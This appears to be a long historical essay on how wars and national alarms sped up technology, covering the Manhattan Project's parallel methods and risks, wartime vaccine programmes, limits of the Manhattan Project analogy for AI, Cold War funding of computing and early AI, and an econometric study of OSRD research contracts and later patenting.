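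Trying several methods at once saves time. Suppose an organisation has three methods, each of which takes two years to try and has an independent 50% chance of working. If it tries them one after another, it has a 50% chance of success within two years, 75% within four and 87.5% within six. If it tries all three at once, it has an 87.5% chance within two years. When at least one method works, the average wait falls from about 3.1 years to 2.

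Running the methods in parallel costs considerably more, because it always means paying for all three, while trying them in turn and stopping at the first success means paying for 1.75 on average. A government that expects its enemy to have the weapon in three years would accept the extra cost, though a company might sensibly prefer to save the money.

Funding several methods in parallel helps even when every method is certain to work, as long as nobody knows how long each will take. If each takes two, three or four years with equal probability, a single method takes three years on average, but the fastest of three takes only two and a third. All of this assumes that the methods succeed or fail independently, whereas all four routes would have failed together if a bomb had been physically impossible.

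In the real programme, managers dropped the centrifuge in November 1942 after trial machines repeatedly shook themselves apart, and none of the remaining methods could enrich the uranium enough in time on its own. General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who ran the project, eventually used them in sequence, along with a fourth method, thermal diffusion, which the project's leaders had passed over and the Navy had continued to develop independently. Thermal diffusion raised the share of uranium-235 from 0.72% to 0.86%, gaseous diffusion raised it to 23%, and electromagnetic separation raised it to an average of 84%, on Wellerstein's figures. Parallel funding let the project combine methods that were insufficient alone, a benefit that the example's simple arithmetic leaves out.

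In the summer of 1944, Los Alamos found that plutonium from reactors would go off too early in the planned gun design, which fired one piece of material into another. The laboratory reorganised itself around implosion, a much harder design in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. The gun design still worked with uranium, so the project had a fallback.

The Manhattan Project relied on the methods that could be ready in 1945. German and Austrian scientists working in the Soviet Union later perfected the centrifuge, which has since become the standard way to enrich uranium.

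### Building before the science was settled

On 1 December 1942, Groves told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building the plutonium plant, a day before the first controlled chain reaction took place in Chicago. DuPont had already warned him that mass production by 1945 was unlikely. Work on Y-12, the magnetic separation plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, began a month before its engineers had fixed the design. At the gaseous diffusion plant, builders put up a complex half a mile long before anyone could make a satisfactory barrier for it.

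Engineers normally build a small pilot plant first, to find faults cheaply. The Manhattan Project largely skipped this stage for its uranium plants. Gosling's claim that the project eliminated the stage entirely is a little too sweeping, since the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* lists a pilot reactor and chemical separation plant at Oak Ridge. Skipping the stage caused problems at Y-12, one of the uranium plants. When its first unit started up in the autumn of 1943, vacuum tanks leaked and slid out of line, welds failed, and rust and dirt in the cooling oil short-circuited the magnets. Groves shut the unit down in December. The first four units did not run together until April 1944, four months late.

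It is hard to know whether skipping the pilot plant saved time overall, though a pilot would probably have taken longer than four months. Caution saved time in at least one case. DuPont's engineers gave the first big reactor at Hanford, Washington, room for more fuel than the physicists thought it needed. Soon after the reactor started in September 1944, a by-product of fission began absorbing neutrons and shut it down. Loading the extra fuel got it running again without a redesign.

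The Manhattan Project had almost unlimited money and materials. Copper was scarce, so the Army borrowed nearly 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind Y-12's magnets. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what the Congressional Research Service calls a "blank check", although according to Groves they did not know what it was for. Gosling considers secrecy a blessing in disguise because it freed Groves from ordinary peacetime politics. Secrecy also shielded him from people who might have asked whether the steel and engineers would be more useful elsewhere.

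### The other countries at war

War alone was not enough to produce an atomic bomb. By 1942 six countries had looked into fission for military purposes, but only the United States built a weapon before the war ended.

Germany had a head start but decided against building an atomic bomb. In early 1942, just as the Americans were expanding their programme, the German army reviewed the work and judged a bomb feasible but too slow, costly and risky. The army also expected the war to be won soon. Wellerstein stresses that this decision was about resources and owed little to ignorance. Germany continued a small reactor programme, which never produced a working reactor.

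The German occupation ended French research in June 1940. Britain had done the best early analysis but lacked the resources to build the factories while fighting for survival, so it sent its scientists to join the Americans. Japanese physicists built several cyclotrons (machines that accelerate particles), but a bomb could not remain a high priority as shortages grew. The Soviet programme sped up only towards the end of the war. It tested its first weapon in 1949, with help from spies inside the American project.

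The American decision was a close one. Vannevar Bush, who headed OSRD, doubted that uranium was worth the scientists it would take away from other war work. A British report changed his mind in the summer of 1941 by estimating that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of uranium-235 and might be ready in two years. Its calculations were too optimistic, and the Germans had come closer to the right amount. Roosevelt then approved the programme, apparently without consulting anyone outside Bush's circle. Wellerstein thinks that if more people had been involved, the United States might well have delayed the effort or avoided it.

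The war gave several governments a motive, but the outcome also depended on wealth, safety from bombing, an overly optimistic error and one president's willingness to gamble. Given these conditions, the acceleration looks large. Only governments wanted an atomic bomb, and it is hard to imagine one spending $2 billion in peacetime on a device that Enrico Fermi, who built the Chicago reactor, had considered unlikely in 1939. Without the war, the bomb would probably not have arrived before the 1950s. The dates of the later Soviet and British bombs don't show how long it would have taken, since both countries already knew that a bomb would work and were responding to America's.

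### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy if they collide hard enough, so a hot enough explosion might start a reaction that spread around the world. Hans Bethe, another theorist, dismissed the idea at once. Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, took it more seriously. He later told the novelist Pearl Buck that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run such a risk, a remark quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

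Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski. Bethe recalled in a 1991 interview that Konopinski had shown igniting the atmosphere to be "incredibly impossible" (Today I Found Out, *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*). Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the reasoning in a 1946 report, LA-602.

A fire spreads only if the burning part produces heat faster than it loses it. In very hot air, fusing nitrogen would produce heat, but fast-moving electrons would radiate energy away. The three physicists called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor". The reaction dies out if this ratio stays above one, and they found that it did at every temperature. Reaching the dangerous range would take bombs of more than 1,000 cubic metres, far larger than any then planned. Even then, the electrons would lose more energy in collisions with light, which would rule out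 a chain reaction. The report still recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

The Manhattan Project's check on whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere is often described as a model of responsible science. To some extent it was, because the scientists investigated the danger before the test. But the check needed only a few theorists and delayed nothing, so it doesn't show how the project would have responded to a result that set it back a year. The scientists who did the check were also building the bomb, and the formal report appeared a year after the first test. When James Conant, Vannevar Bush's deputy, saw the flash from that test, he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

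Compton was less careful about a smaller danger, that the experimental reactor might run out of control. He had it built under the stands of a Chicago sports field, in the middle of the city, without telling Groves or the committee that oversaw the work. When they found out in November 1942, Groves and a group of scientists spent several days satisfying themselves that a runaway reaction was unlikely, and then they let the project go ahead there.

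### Workers, patients and neighbours

The project took more risks with people who had no say in it. From April 1945, its doctors, and later their successors, injected eighteen hospital patients with plutonium, apparently without telling most of them what it was. To help protect workers, they wanted to learn how quickly the body gets rid of plutonium, so that they could estimate a worker's exposure from a urine sample.

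In Dayton, Ohio, the Manhattan Project converted a playhouse to produce polonium, which is intensely radioactive and poisonous, without the neighbours' knowledge. Families living on land the project took for its main sites sometimes had 30 days to leave. At Hanford, engineers put radioactive waste into temporary storage, intending to deal with it properly when they had more time, and their successors continued the practice for decades.

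Wartime haste explains only part of the project's safety record. Two Los Alamos physicists, Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin, died of radiation poisoning after separate accidents with the same plutonium core. Daghlian's accident came days after Japan announced its surrender, and Slotin's came nine months later. People were still working the way they had during the war, although the deadline was gone.

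### Continuing after the race was over

In October 1941 the physicist Ernest Lawrence argued for haste in a letter to Compton, which the Nuclear Museum reproduces. He wrote that it would be no calamity if uranium turned out to have no military use, but that if it did have one and an enemy developed it first, the result might be "a tragic disaster". This argument is good as long as an enemy is also trying to build a bomb. But by late 1944 the project's leaders were more or less convinced that Germany was not.

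Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team, left Los Alamos at the end of that year because his reason for coming no longer applied. He is the only scientist known to have left on those grounds. The target had moved from Germany to Japan, a change Wellerstein describes as almost imperceptible. The unfinished war in the Pacific was a real reason to continue. The Diff's *Longreads Open Thread 145*, summarising an engineering history by Brian Potter, adds the less respectable reason that officials did not want to have spent unprecedented sums on something that contributed nothing.

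Some scientists tried to reopen the question. In June 1945 a committee at Chicago under James Franck argued against using the bomb first on a city, and proposed demonstrating it to Japan without killing anyone. A panel of Compton, Fermi, Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, advised against a demonstration. Oppenheimer had discouraged such discussions at his own laboratory, saying these were matters for politicians. He, Bush and Conant also feared a future arms race, and believed that a horrifying first use would do most to persuade governments to accept international control.

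None of these men was careless about consequences. But by 1945 the project had factories, a timetable and a budget to justify, and anyone who wanted to stop it had to argue against all three.

### Two vaccine programmes

The Rockefeller Foundation also hurried to make a yellow fever vaccine for the US Army during the war, using human blood serum to keep it stable. Doctors in Brazil had already seen jaundice among people who received a similar vaccine, and had switched to a recipe without serum. The American vaccine still contained serum, and some batches carried the virus now called hepatitis B. In 1942 about 50,000 soldiers were hospitalized with jaundice and dozens died. After testing veterans' blood in the 1980s, researchers estimated that some 330,000 men had been infected. The Army changed to a serum-free vaccine in April 1942, within months of the first cases. Since the safer recipe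 already existed, heeding the Brazilian warning at the start would have caused little delay.

Operation Warp Speed, the US government's Covid-19 vaccine programme announced in May 2020, used two of the Manhattan Project's methods. It backed several candidates based on different technologies, and it paid companies to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Some of these investments did badly. Sanofi and GSK's vaccine fell far behind after a weak early result in older people, and AstraZeneca's never received American authorisation.

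The government mostly risked money, and did not gamble in the same way with the people who would get the injections. Each leading candidate went through a trial with tens of thousands of volunteers, some of whom received a placebo. The drug regulator also wanted at least two months of follow-up for at least half of the participants before it would consider emergency authorisation. It authorised the first two vaccines in December 2020, less than a year after Chinese scientists had published the virus's genetic sequence. Regulators accepted less long-term evidence than they would for a normal approval.

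Both vaccine programmes were urgent but took opposite kinds of risk, so urgency does not determine which risks a crash programme will run. Warp Speed faced a regulator with the legal power to refuse its vaccines, and a public that could read the trial results and decline vaccination. No comparable checks constrained Groves or protected the soldiers vaccinated in 1942.

### Where the analogy with AI fails

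American officials have repeatedly compared AI development to the Manhattan Project. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026), published in the defence-policy magazine War on the Rocks, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting policy. It does find one useful likeness, which is that an American president can order a nuclear strike alone and the head of an AI company can likewise make a decision affecting millions of people. But a missile does its damage directly, whereas harm from an AI system comes later, when people misuse what the company has released. The Manhattan Project had no equivalent of a public release, since the government owned every bomb and decided where each one went. Even a perfect copy of the project's safety practices would therefore leave out much of what an AI developer has to worry about.

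The historian Adam Tooze objects to comparing AI with the Manhattan Project on economic grounds. In *Against historic normalization*, a newsletter about his Financial Times column, Tooze (2026) says that "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering" drive today's dangerous technologies. He also cites a colleague's observation that stopping the bomb project in 1942 would not have crashed the stock market. In the column, which the newspaper Al Bayan printed in Arabic as *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI is not the new Manhattan Project"), he calls the project a model of state industrial policy and traces AI to companies that sold search and advertising.

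He is right about where AI came from, though a war could bring the state in later. Spending figures suggest that the state's role would then differ from its role in 1942. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* calculates that 0.4% of American output, the bomb project's peak, comes to about $122 billion a year today. Slok's *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the biggest cloud-computing companies' capital spending at 1.4% of output in 2025, and forecasters expect about 3% a year from 2027. Not all of that is for AI, but the gap is wide. Roosevelt's money created an industry that barely existed. A government entering AI now could add more by giving chosen developers first claim on chips and electricity, or by exempting them from rules, than by funding them.

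The goal of an AI crash programme would also be harder to define than that of the Manhattan Project. The Congressional Research Service, writing about energy research in 2009, observed that the bomb project had one clear aim and one customer, the government, and that comparisons with it weaken when a programme has many aims and private buyers. A test explosion can show that a bomb works, but there is no agreed test for AGI, so the people running an AI crash programme might not know when they had finished.

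Rival companies are already funding parallel efforts to build advanced AI, but these efforts are less independent than the routes to the bomb that Groves funded in the Manhattan Project. They rely on similar methods and on the same few makers of advanced chips, so a war that cut off those suppliers would delay them all.

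## Cold War alarms and the funding of computers and early AI

Between 1949 and 1991, American officials repeatedly feared that a rival was about to overtake the United States, but no enemy bombed an American laboratory. The period therefore comes closer than the Second World War to showing how fear affects computing without wartime destruction. The first Soviet atomic bomb, Sputnik and a Japanese computer project each led to new government spending on computers or AI, and the Gulf War led to a claim that the spending on AI had paid for itself. The Vietnam War, however, made open-ended research harder to fund.

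### Whirlwind, SAGE and core memory

The Whirlwind computer began in 1944 as part of a flight simulator. The Navy wanted one machine that could imitate any aircraft, and Jay Forrester, a graduate student at MIT, led the work on its controls. A simulator has to respond to the pilot at once, or in "real time", and the analogue equipment Forrester tried first was too slow. After learning about ENIAC, he switched to a digital design and soon cared more about the computer than the simulator.

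Forrester's estimate of Whirlwind's cost rose from $875,000 to almost $3 million by 1947. For the 1949 financial year, according to *Military Roots*, MIT asked for nearly $1.5 million, about 80% of the Office of Naval Research's budget for mathematics. Forrester's group defended the project with a $2 billion, fifteen-year plan for military computing that included air traffic control and missile guidance. The Navy reduced the funding anyway, and in 1950 a review panel concluded that Whirlwind had no suitable mission. For 1951 the Navy planned to provide only $250,000.

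By then the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb and the Korean War had begun. The Air Force urgently wanted a defence against Soviet bombers, and George Valley, an MIT physicist who chaired its air-defence committee, saw that Whirlwind could process radar reports as they came in. The Air Force took over most of the funding and eventually spent $13.8 million on Whirlwind, compared with the Navy's $3.6 million, according to the National Research Council.

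Whirlwind's most important product was magnetic-core memory, a grid of wires with a tiny magnetic ring at each crossing. The direction of a ring's magnetism stores a 1 or a 0. To write a digit, the computer sends half the current needed to flip a ring along one horizontal wire and half along one vertical wire, so only the ring where they cross receives enough to flip. To read a digit, the computer sets the ring to 0. If the ring held a 1, it flips and causes a pulse in another wire, and the computer then has to write the 1 back.

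Computers that used mercury delay lines had to wait for the right pulse to come round, and memories based on display tubes were unreliable. Core memory gave quick access to any digit. By 1953 it was Whirlwind's only main memory, with an access time of nine millionths of a second, and it remained the standard technology until the early 1970s.

Computers would probably have had core memory even without the Soviet bomb. Forrester started working on it in 1949, before the Air Force rescued his project, and that year An Wang at Harvard and Jan Rajchman at the electronics company RCA were exploring the same idea. Forrester's version was better, but every computer maker needed faster memory, and someone would have improved the other versions. These parallel efforts are weaker evidence that core memory would have appeared without military research, because Harvard and RCA were both doing computer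 work under military contracts.

The Air Force used Whirlwind's successors in SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, a network of 23 air-defence centres. Telephone lines carried radar data to each centre, where operators tracked aircraft on screens and a second computer was on standby in case the first failed. The first centre opened in 1958 and the last in 1963. SAGE cost $8 billion to $12 billion in total; Whirlwind had cost about 0.2 per cent of the lower figure. By 1963 the main threat came from missiles, so SAGE was already out of date as a defence.

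The rest of the money still helped computing, because it paid companies to build and run the machines in quantity. IBM made 56 computers for SAGE, earned over $500 million and had 7,000 to 8,000 employees on the project at its peak. It learned to manufacture core memory and to build systems that ran continuously and communicated over telephone lines. IBM then applied much of this experience to SABRE, an airline reservation system that it marketed in 1964.

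SAGE also trained programmers. The RAND Corporation, an Air Force research institute, set up the Systems Development Corporation to write SAGE's software. By 1963 the new organisation had trained more than 10,000 people, 6,000 of whom had left for other employers. Its policy was not to match outside salary offers.

Airlines would eventually have paid for real-time networks, but no airline in 1951 could have spent billions to find out whether they worked. Without the alarm over Soviet bombers, these networks would probably have arrived several years later, and core memory would probably also have been delayed, but by less.

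### Government money and commercial demand

SAGE was the largest of many government computer projects. Flamm's *The Federal Partnership with U.S. Industry in U.S. Computer Research* estimates how much of American computer-hardware firms' research and development the federal government funded.

| Period | Federal share of computer makers' research and development |
|---|---|
| 1950s | Perhaps 60% |
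| Mid-1960s | About a third |
| 1975 | 22% |
| 1980 | 13% |
| Mid-1980s | 15% |
| 1990 | 6% |

These percentages do not measure what firms would have spent without federal funding. Some federal money probably paid for research that IBM or RCA would have done anyway, while some drew in private money, as with IBM's 650, the best-selling computer of the 1950s, with 1,800 sold. Mowery notes in *Federal policy and the development of semiconductors, computer hardware, and computer software* that IBM expected to sell 250 of the machines, 50 of them to the government, and that the expected government sales influenced its decision to develop the 650 fully.

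Commercial demand then grew much faster than government demand. Flamm estimates that by 1966 the federal government had no more than 10% of the computers installed in the country. It still accounted for more than 40% of sales in the highest performance class in 1972. IBM's success also owed much to its long experience of making and selling office equipment. The National Research Council stresses that companies had to invest heavily in factories and marketing before federally funded inventions became products.

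The United States would have had a computer industry without the Cold War, since banks, insurers and airlines had plenty of work for computers. But it would probably have made fewer very fast machines and grown more slowly in the 1950s, when few businesses knew how useful a computer would be to them. Because the federal share had fallen, a new alarm could affect the industry much less in the 1980s than in 1950.

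### Sputnik and the first AI laboratories

After Sputnik, the Eisenhower administration created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in 1958 to prevent further technological surprises. ARPA was supposed to run military space projects, but it lost nearly all of that work to NASA within months. It took up missile defence and nuclear test detection, and opened a computing office only in 1962. President Kennedy had asked for better command and control of the armed forces, and no military service had a strong claim on computing. Sputnik therefore led to AI funding only indirectly, by leaving the Defense Department with a well-funded agency that was free to choose new fields.

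The first head of the computing office, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, wanted people to work with computers interactively. At the time, users of a large computer normally handed in their programs and waited for results. With *time-sharing*, a computer switched among many users so quickly that each seemed to have it to themselves. Sharing also saved money, because a computer that cost twice as much was roughly four times as powerful. Ten users who pooled their money could buy a machine about a hundred times as powerful as one they could each buy alone, which gave each user about ten times as much computing power.

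Time-sharing existed before ARPA funded it. MIT had a working system in 1961, designed under a National Science Foundation grant, and two other organisations had built their own. In 1963 Licklider, at ARPA, began funding MIT's Project MAC, which received about $25 million by 1970. MIT's original system eventually served 30 people at a time, and the project's later system, Multics, served 300. IBM had been unwilling to modify its machines for Multics, but the project's early results persuaded it and other manufacturers to take time-sharing seriously. By 1967 twenty firms were selling time-shared computing to businesses. Time-sharing would have spread without Sputnik, though probably a few years later.

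AI is a stronger case because its private backers were losing interest. *Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the National Research Council's study, describes how the Rockefeller Foundation paid $7,500 for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched the field, and IBM and Bell Laboratories supported their own researchers. The military already funded some early work on a small scale, including a theorem-proving program at RAND. John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky started MIT's AI project in 1957 with one room, a secretary and two programmers. Around 1960 an internal IBM report argued strongly against broad support for AI.

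ARPA's money turned small AI groups at MIT, Carnegie Tech and Stanford into large laboratories. At MIT, about a third of Project MAC's annual budget of $2.3 million went to AI, with few specific objectives. Licklider justified the research to the military as a contribution to command and control, but he let scientists work on language, vision or problem-solving as they saw fit. A manager in his office needed to convince only two superiors to start a project, and contracts often ran for several years. Allen Newell, a pioneer at Carnegie Tech, later wrote that such support "had not been in our wildest imaginings".

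It is hard to see who other than ARPA would have funded AI research in the 1960s. Without ARPA, AI would probably have remained a small university subject for years longer. Waltz goes further in *Artificial Intelligence*, saying that without three decades of federal support for basic AI research, products such as telephone systems that understand speech would not yet have existed when he wrote.

The history of speech recognition suggests that he overstates the case. Federal money sped up the technology's development, but companies had their own reasons to pursue it. Bell Laboratories had studied the problem since the 1950s. ARPA spent $3 million a year on it from 1971, then ended the programme after five years in a dispute over test results, while IBM kept working. The most successful products used statistical methods from outside mainstream AI. But one of the first systems to apply those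 methods to continuous speech came from the ARPA programme at Carnegie, and the system's developers later founded a leading speech-software company.

### Vietnam and the Mansfield Amendment

The Vietnam War tightened the Pentagon's research budgets and turned many students against military work on campus. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from funding research without a "direct or apparent relationship" to a specific military function. The rule did not last long, but it changed what AI researchers had to promise to get funding.

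At first some programme managers just rewrote their project descriptions, and ARPA's AI funding for MIT, Carnegie and Stanford hardly fell. But the agency now wanted interim reports and practical results, and it moved money from basic research to what it called exploratory development. The National Research Council reports that military funding for mathematics and computer science reached a two-decade low in 1975. The National Science Foundation raised basic research spending at its main computing office from $4.1 million in 1971 to $9 million in 1973, but this made up for only part of the military cuts.

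Scepticism about AI was another cause. In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical review of AI that singled out robotics, and an American panel then raised some of the same doubts. ARPA moved money away from robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute, home of the pioneering robot Shakey. Invention continued despite the emphasis on applications. Robert Kahn, who joined ARPA in 1972, worked with Vinton Cerf on the protocols that became the basis of the internet.

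A war abroad did not guarantee more money or freedom for computer science. After the Soviet bomb and Sputnik, officials thought new technology might protect the country, so they were willing to wait for research to produce results. But the Vietnam War was expensive and already under way, and it made Congress suspicious of military research whose purpose members could not see.

### Japan's Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing

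In the early 1980s Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry sponsored the Fifth Generation project, an attempt to build computers designed for AI. Japanese firms had already taken much of the market for memory chips, and many Americans feared they would do the same with computers. The fear was mainly economic, but ARPA, by then called DARPA, argued that national security depended on a strong computer industry.

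DARPA presented the Strategic Computing Initiative to Congress in 1983. The National Research Council gives its planned cost as $600 million, and National Academies Press as $1 billion over ten years; the smaller sum probably covers only the first part of the plan. DARPA wanted the initiative to make AI programs run a thousand times faster, improve speech understanding and create an American AI industry. It also promised the Army a vehicle that could drive itself across hostile terrain, Air Force pilots an assistant that obeyed spoken commands, and naval commanders a system to help them manage battles.

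DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, wanted military products with deadlines because he doubted that Congress would pay for a general "technology base", according to a history quoted by the Good Science Project. Licklider had avoided such commitments. About half or more of the new money went to industry, and over 20 of the 30 main contractors for software and AI were established defence firms.

Total federal funding for AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, and spending on basic research roughly doubled. But contractors had trouble meeting the main projects' milestones, either because the AI did not work well enough or because they could not fit it into larger military systems. Customers also began to doubt expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. Some researchers later called the 1980s "years of distraction" because demonstrations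 had tied them to overly specific promises.

The market for LISP machines, expensive computers built to run AI's main programming language, collapsed as well. Cheaper workstations replaced them, especially those of Sun Microsystems. DARPA had helped to create both the LISP-machine boom and Sun. Sun's first product grew out of a DARPA chip-design programme that began in 1978 and let researchers shape much of its content. Universities and other institutions buying with DARPA money accounted for 80% of Sun's sales in its first year.

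Strategic Computing restarted DARPA's work on speech recognition in 1984, with annual tests that spread the best methods quickly among laboratories, so Flamm is a little harsh in writing that it vanished "with barely a ripple". He is right about the computer industry as a whole, since the federal share of hardware makers' research hardly rose in the first half of the 1980s. Without the alarm about Japan, speech recognition might have advanced more slowly, but commercial computing would have developed much as it did.

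### Did DART repay thirty years of AI funding?

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the US military had to move a large force to Saudi Arabia. It used a program called the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) to schedule the transport of troops, vehicles, food and ammunition from Europe. People often cite DART as proof that military spending on AI was worthwhile.

An early version of the claim appears in the US Commerce Department's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* (1994), which says that DART "reportedly" more than offset all the money ARPA had put into AI research over thirty years. The passage gives no sum and does not name who reported this. In *Smart Planning*, the planning researcher Tate (1996) cited the assessment but dropped the word "reportedly" and included other agencies' spending, writing that DART had paid back all US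 government investment in AI over that period.

Funding records show that DARPA spent about $735 million on AI research between 1984 and 1988, and that the federal government as a whole spent over $1 billion. DART would have had to save more than $735 million to justify the Commerce Department's version and more than $1 billion to justify Tate's, even before counting the other 25 years. Better scheduling could save a great deal in an operation of that size. But calculating how much would require an estimate of what the same deployment would have cost with the older planning methods, and neither source gives one.

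Both sources also had reasons to repeat a good story. The assessment warned that falling defence budgets threatened AI research, and Tate was introducing the published results of the programme that had produced DART. The assessment gives more detail about another program, which planned how to load cargo aircraft and cut the time needed from about a week to about an hour. DART was probably useful, but the claim that it repaid decades of funding is a rumour that an official source repeated.

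Even if the claim were true, it would be about how valuable the research was, not how fast it progressed. The planning programme behind DART began in 1989, the year before the invasion, and its funding eventually reached about $66 million. The war created urgent demand for work the programme's researchers had already started.

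## Measured gains from wartime research spending

The story about DART includes no comparison that anyone could check. For some earlier wars, economists have compared places, industries or fields that the war strongly affected with others that it barely affected. The most detailed of these studies concerns OSRD, which ran most American wartime research contracts. Where OSRD had paid for inventions, people were filing many more patents a generation later. The study provides much less evidence about whether the United States as a whole invented more.

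### How OSRD chose and paid researchers

Before 1940 the federal government paid outside researchers very little, except in agriculture. In June 1940, Vannevar Bush and three other science administrators proposed a committee to put civilian scientists to work on military problems. President Roosevelt approved it the same month, and a year later made it part of the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which could also pay for engineering development and medical research. Annual spending rose from $6.2 million in 1940–41 to $142.5 million in 1942–43. Total spending came to $536 million, over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. Gross and Sampat estimate that this was ten to a hundred times what the whole government had been investing in research.

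OSRD contracted nearly all its research out to universities and firms. Civilian scientists led its divisions, which worked with military officers to identify problems, then drafted a plan and a budget and presented them at a weekly committee meeting. Bush made the decision after the meeting. His first condition was that a project help win the current war. He ranked the atomic bomb above advanced rockets because he expected rockets to matter only in later wars.

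To find contractors, the staff surveyed universities' equipment and researchers and compiled a list nicknamed "the Bible". They picked whoever could produce good results soonest with the least new hiring and building, and gave little weight to cost or to distributing the money widely. Contractors usually began work on a letter of intent, weeks or months before anyone signed a contract. The contract stated a goal and left the method to the researchers. It often ran for only six months, on the understanding that OSRD would extend it if the work went well.

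Companies were harder to recruit than universities because they cared about patents. The first contracts let the government decide who would own any invention, and several firms refused to sign. OSRD then wrote a second version that let companies patent their inventions and let the government use them free of charge for military purposes. The big university laboratories mostly stayed on the original terms.

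Ten universities received 61.5% of the money. MIT alone received 23%, nearly all of it for radar. By the autumn of 1941, OSRD's work involved 78% of the country's leading physicists and 52% of its leading chemists. For the rest of the war, the agency had more trouble finding good researchers than money.

### Comparing counties and fields

OSRD required its contractors to report every invention and kept a card for each one. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-started*, matched these cards to Patent Office records. After adding patents from the Manhattan Project and a few other sources, they had 3,137 OSRD-funded patented inventions. They preferred counting patents to counting dollars because patents show more accurately where the work took place.

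Their unit of comparison is a "cluster", meaning one field of technology in one county. For each cluster they calculated an OSRD rate, the share of patents filed between 1941 and 1948 that OSRD had funded. In communications, the rate was 45.5% in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where Harvard and MIT are, and 6.8% in Essex County, New Jersey. They then estimated this equation over the years 1930 to 1970:

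ln(patents) = βₜ × ln(OSRD rate) + cluster effect + year effect

The cluster effect removes lasting differences between clusters, such as Middlesex's long-standing lead over its neighbours, and the year effect removes changes that all clusters shared. βₜ measures how much faster patenting grew between 1930 and year *t* in clusters with a higher OSRD rate. Because zero has no logarithm, this equation leaves out clusters without OSRD patents. Gross and Sampat therefore ran a second version that sorts clusters with OSRD patents into four groups by OSRD rate and compares each group with the clusters that had none.

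Until 1940, patenting grew at about the same pace in clusters that would later have high and low rates of wartime funding. In the heavily funded clusters, it surged during the war, dropped when the contracts ended and then climbed for two decades. In Middlesex, communications patents rose almost thirtyfold, returned to their pre-war level and by 1965 were more than ten times that level. The table gives the main national estimates, of which those for firms and jobs cover only the electrical and electronic industries.

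| Outcome | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Patents in 1960 | Clusters with double the OSRD rate | 20% more |
| Patents in 1970 | Clusters with double the OSRD rate | 30% more |
| Patents in 1970 | Top quarter of OSRD rates, against clusters with no OSRD patents | 60% more |
| Firms founded in the 1950s | Double the OSRD rate | About 25% more |
| Firms founded in the 1970s | Double the OSRD rate | More than twice as many |
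| Jobs in 1980 | Any OSRD patents, against none | About 90% more |

The patent figures are the most reliable, because the authors could check the prewar trend. The job data come only from 1980, so the authors could not see whether the same counties already had more electrical workers in 1939, and the firm data include only firms that survived to 1980. The job estimates also changed considerably between drafts. NBER's *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs*, a summary of the 2020 version, reports that twice as many OSRD patents were associated with 60 to 65% more jobs. In the later draft, employment more than doubles when the OSRD rate doubles, but that estimate is statistically weak. The conclusion that jobs followed the patents is safer than any particular number.

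### Would the same places have grown anyway?

OSRD did not choose its contractors at random. MIT got the radar laboratory because it had a few people with microwave experience and was close to an airport and the sea. Its ties to OSRD's leaders may also have helped, since Bush had been MIT's vice president and its then president, Karl Compton, sat on the committee. The similar pre-war trends are good evidence that the chosen places were not already pulling ahead, but weaker evidence about the 1950s, when demand for electronics grew nearly everywhere. The main equation removes only changes common to every field, and OSRD spent heavily on electronics, so a general electronics boom would look partly like an effect of OSRD.

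Gross and Sampat also ran the comparison within broad fields, which largely deals with this problem. Among electrical and electronics clusters, the effect reached 40% by 1970, so electronics grew faster where OSRD had spent more, not just faster than other fields. The result also holds when they leave out the states with the most OSRD patents, such as Massachusetts and California.

The effect lasted for decades after OSRD closed. Much of the growth in patenting came from newcomers, including new firms, local firms that switched fields and distant firms that moved research into the cluster. As they arrived, the biggest patent-holder's share of local patents fell. OSRD's former contractors contributed little of the growth. Little of it built directly on OSRD's inventions either, since almost all of it came from patents that did not cite an OSRD patent. The authors conclude that the war had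 gathered enough skilled people and specialized firms in one place to attract more of both, which economists call *agglomeration*. But this happened only in the 5% of counties that had patented most in the 1930s. Elsewhere, wartime contracts had no lasting effect on patenting.

Cold War military spending is the obvious rival explanation, because the armed forces continued to fund research in many of the same counties. Gross and Sampat control for how many of each cluster's post-war patents had government funding, and the OSRD effect hardly changes. This control works well for research contracts but would not capture military purchases. If a company sold transistors to the Air Force and then paid for its own improvements, the patents on those improvements would count as private. The armed forces were still major buyers of semiconductors in 1960, so some of the apparently self-sustaining growth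 probably depended on their orders.

### Why a gap between counties is not a national gain

Suppose two towns each file 100 patents a year before a war, and only one receives research money. If the funded town grows to 150 while the other stays at 100, the country gains 50 patents a year. If researchers simply move, so that the funded town files 120 and the other 80, the country gains none. The funded town ends up 50% ahead in both cases, so comparing the towns cannot show whether the country gained patents.

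Gross and Sampat acknowledge this limit of their design. Some of the growth probably displaced growth elsewhere, since patenting declined after the war in clusters with little OSRD work and some firms moved their research to the favoured counties. The year effect also absorbs any change that happened everywhere at once, so the estimates would be the same if the war had trained better engineers across the whole country or taken them all away from civilian work.

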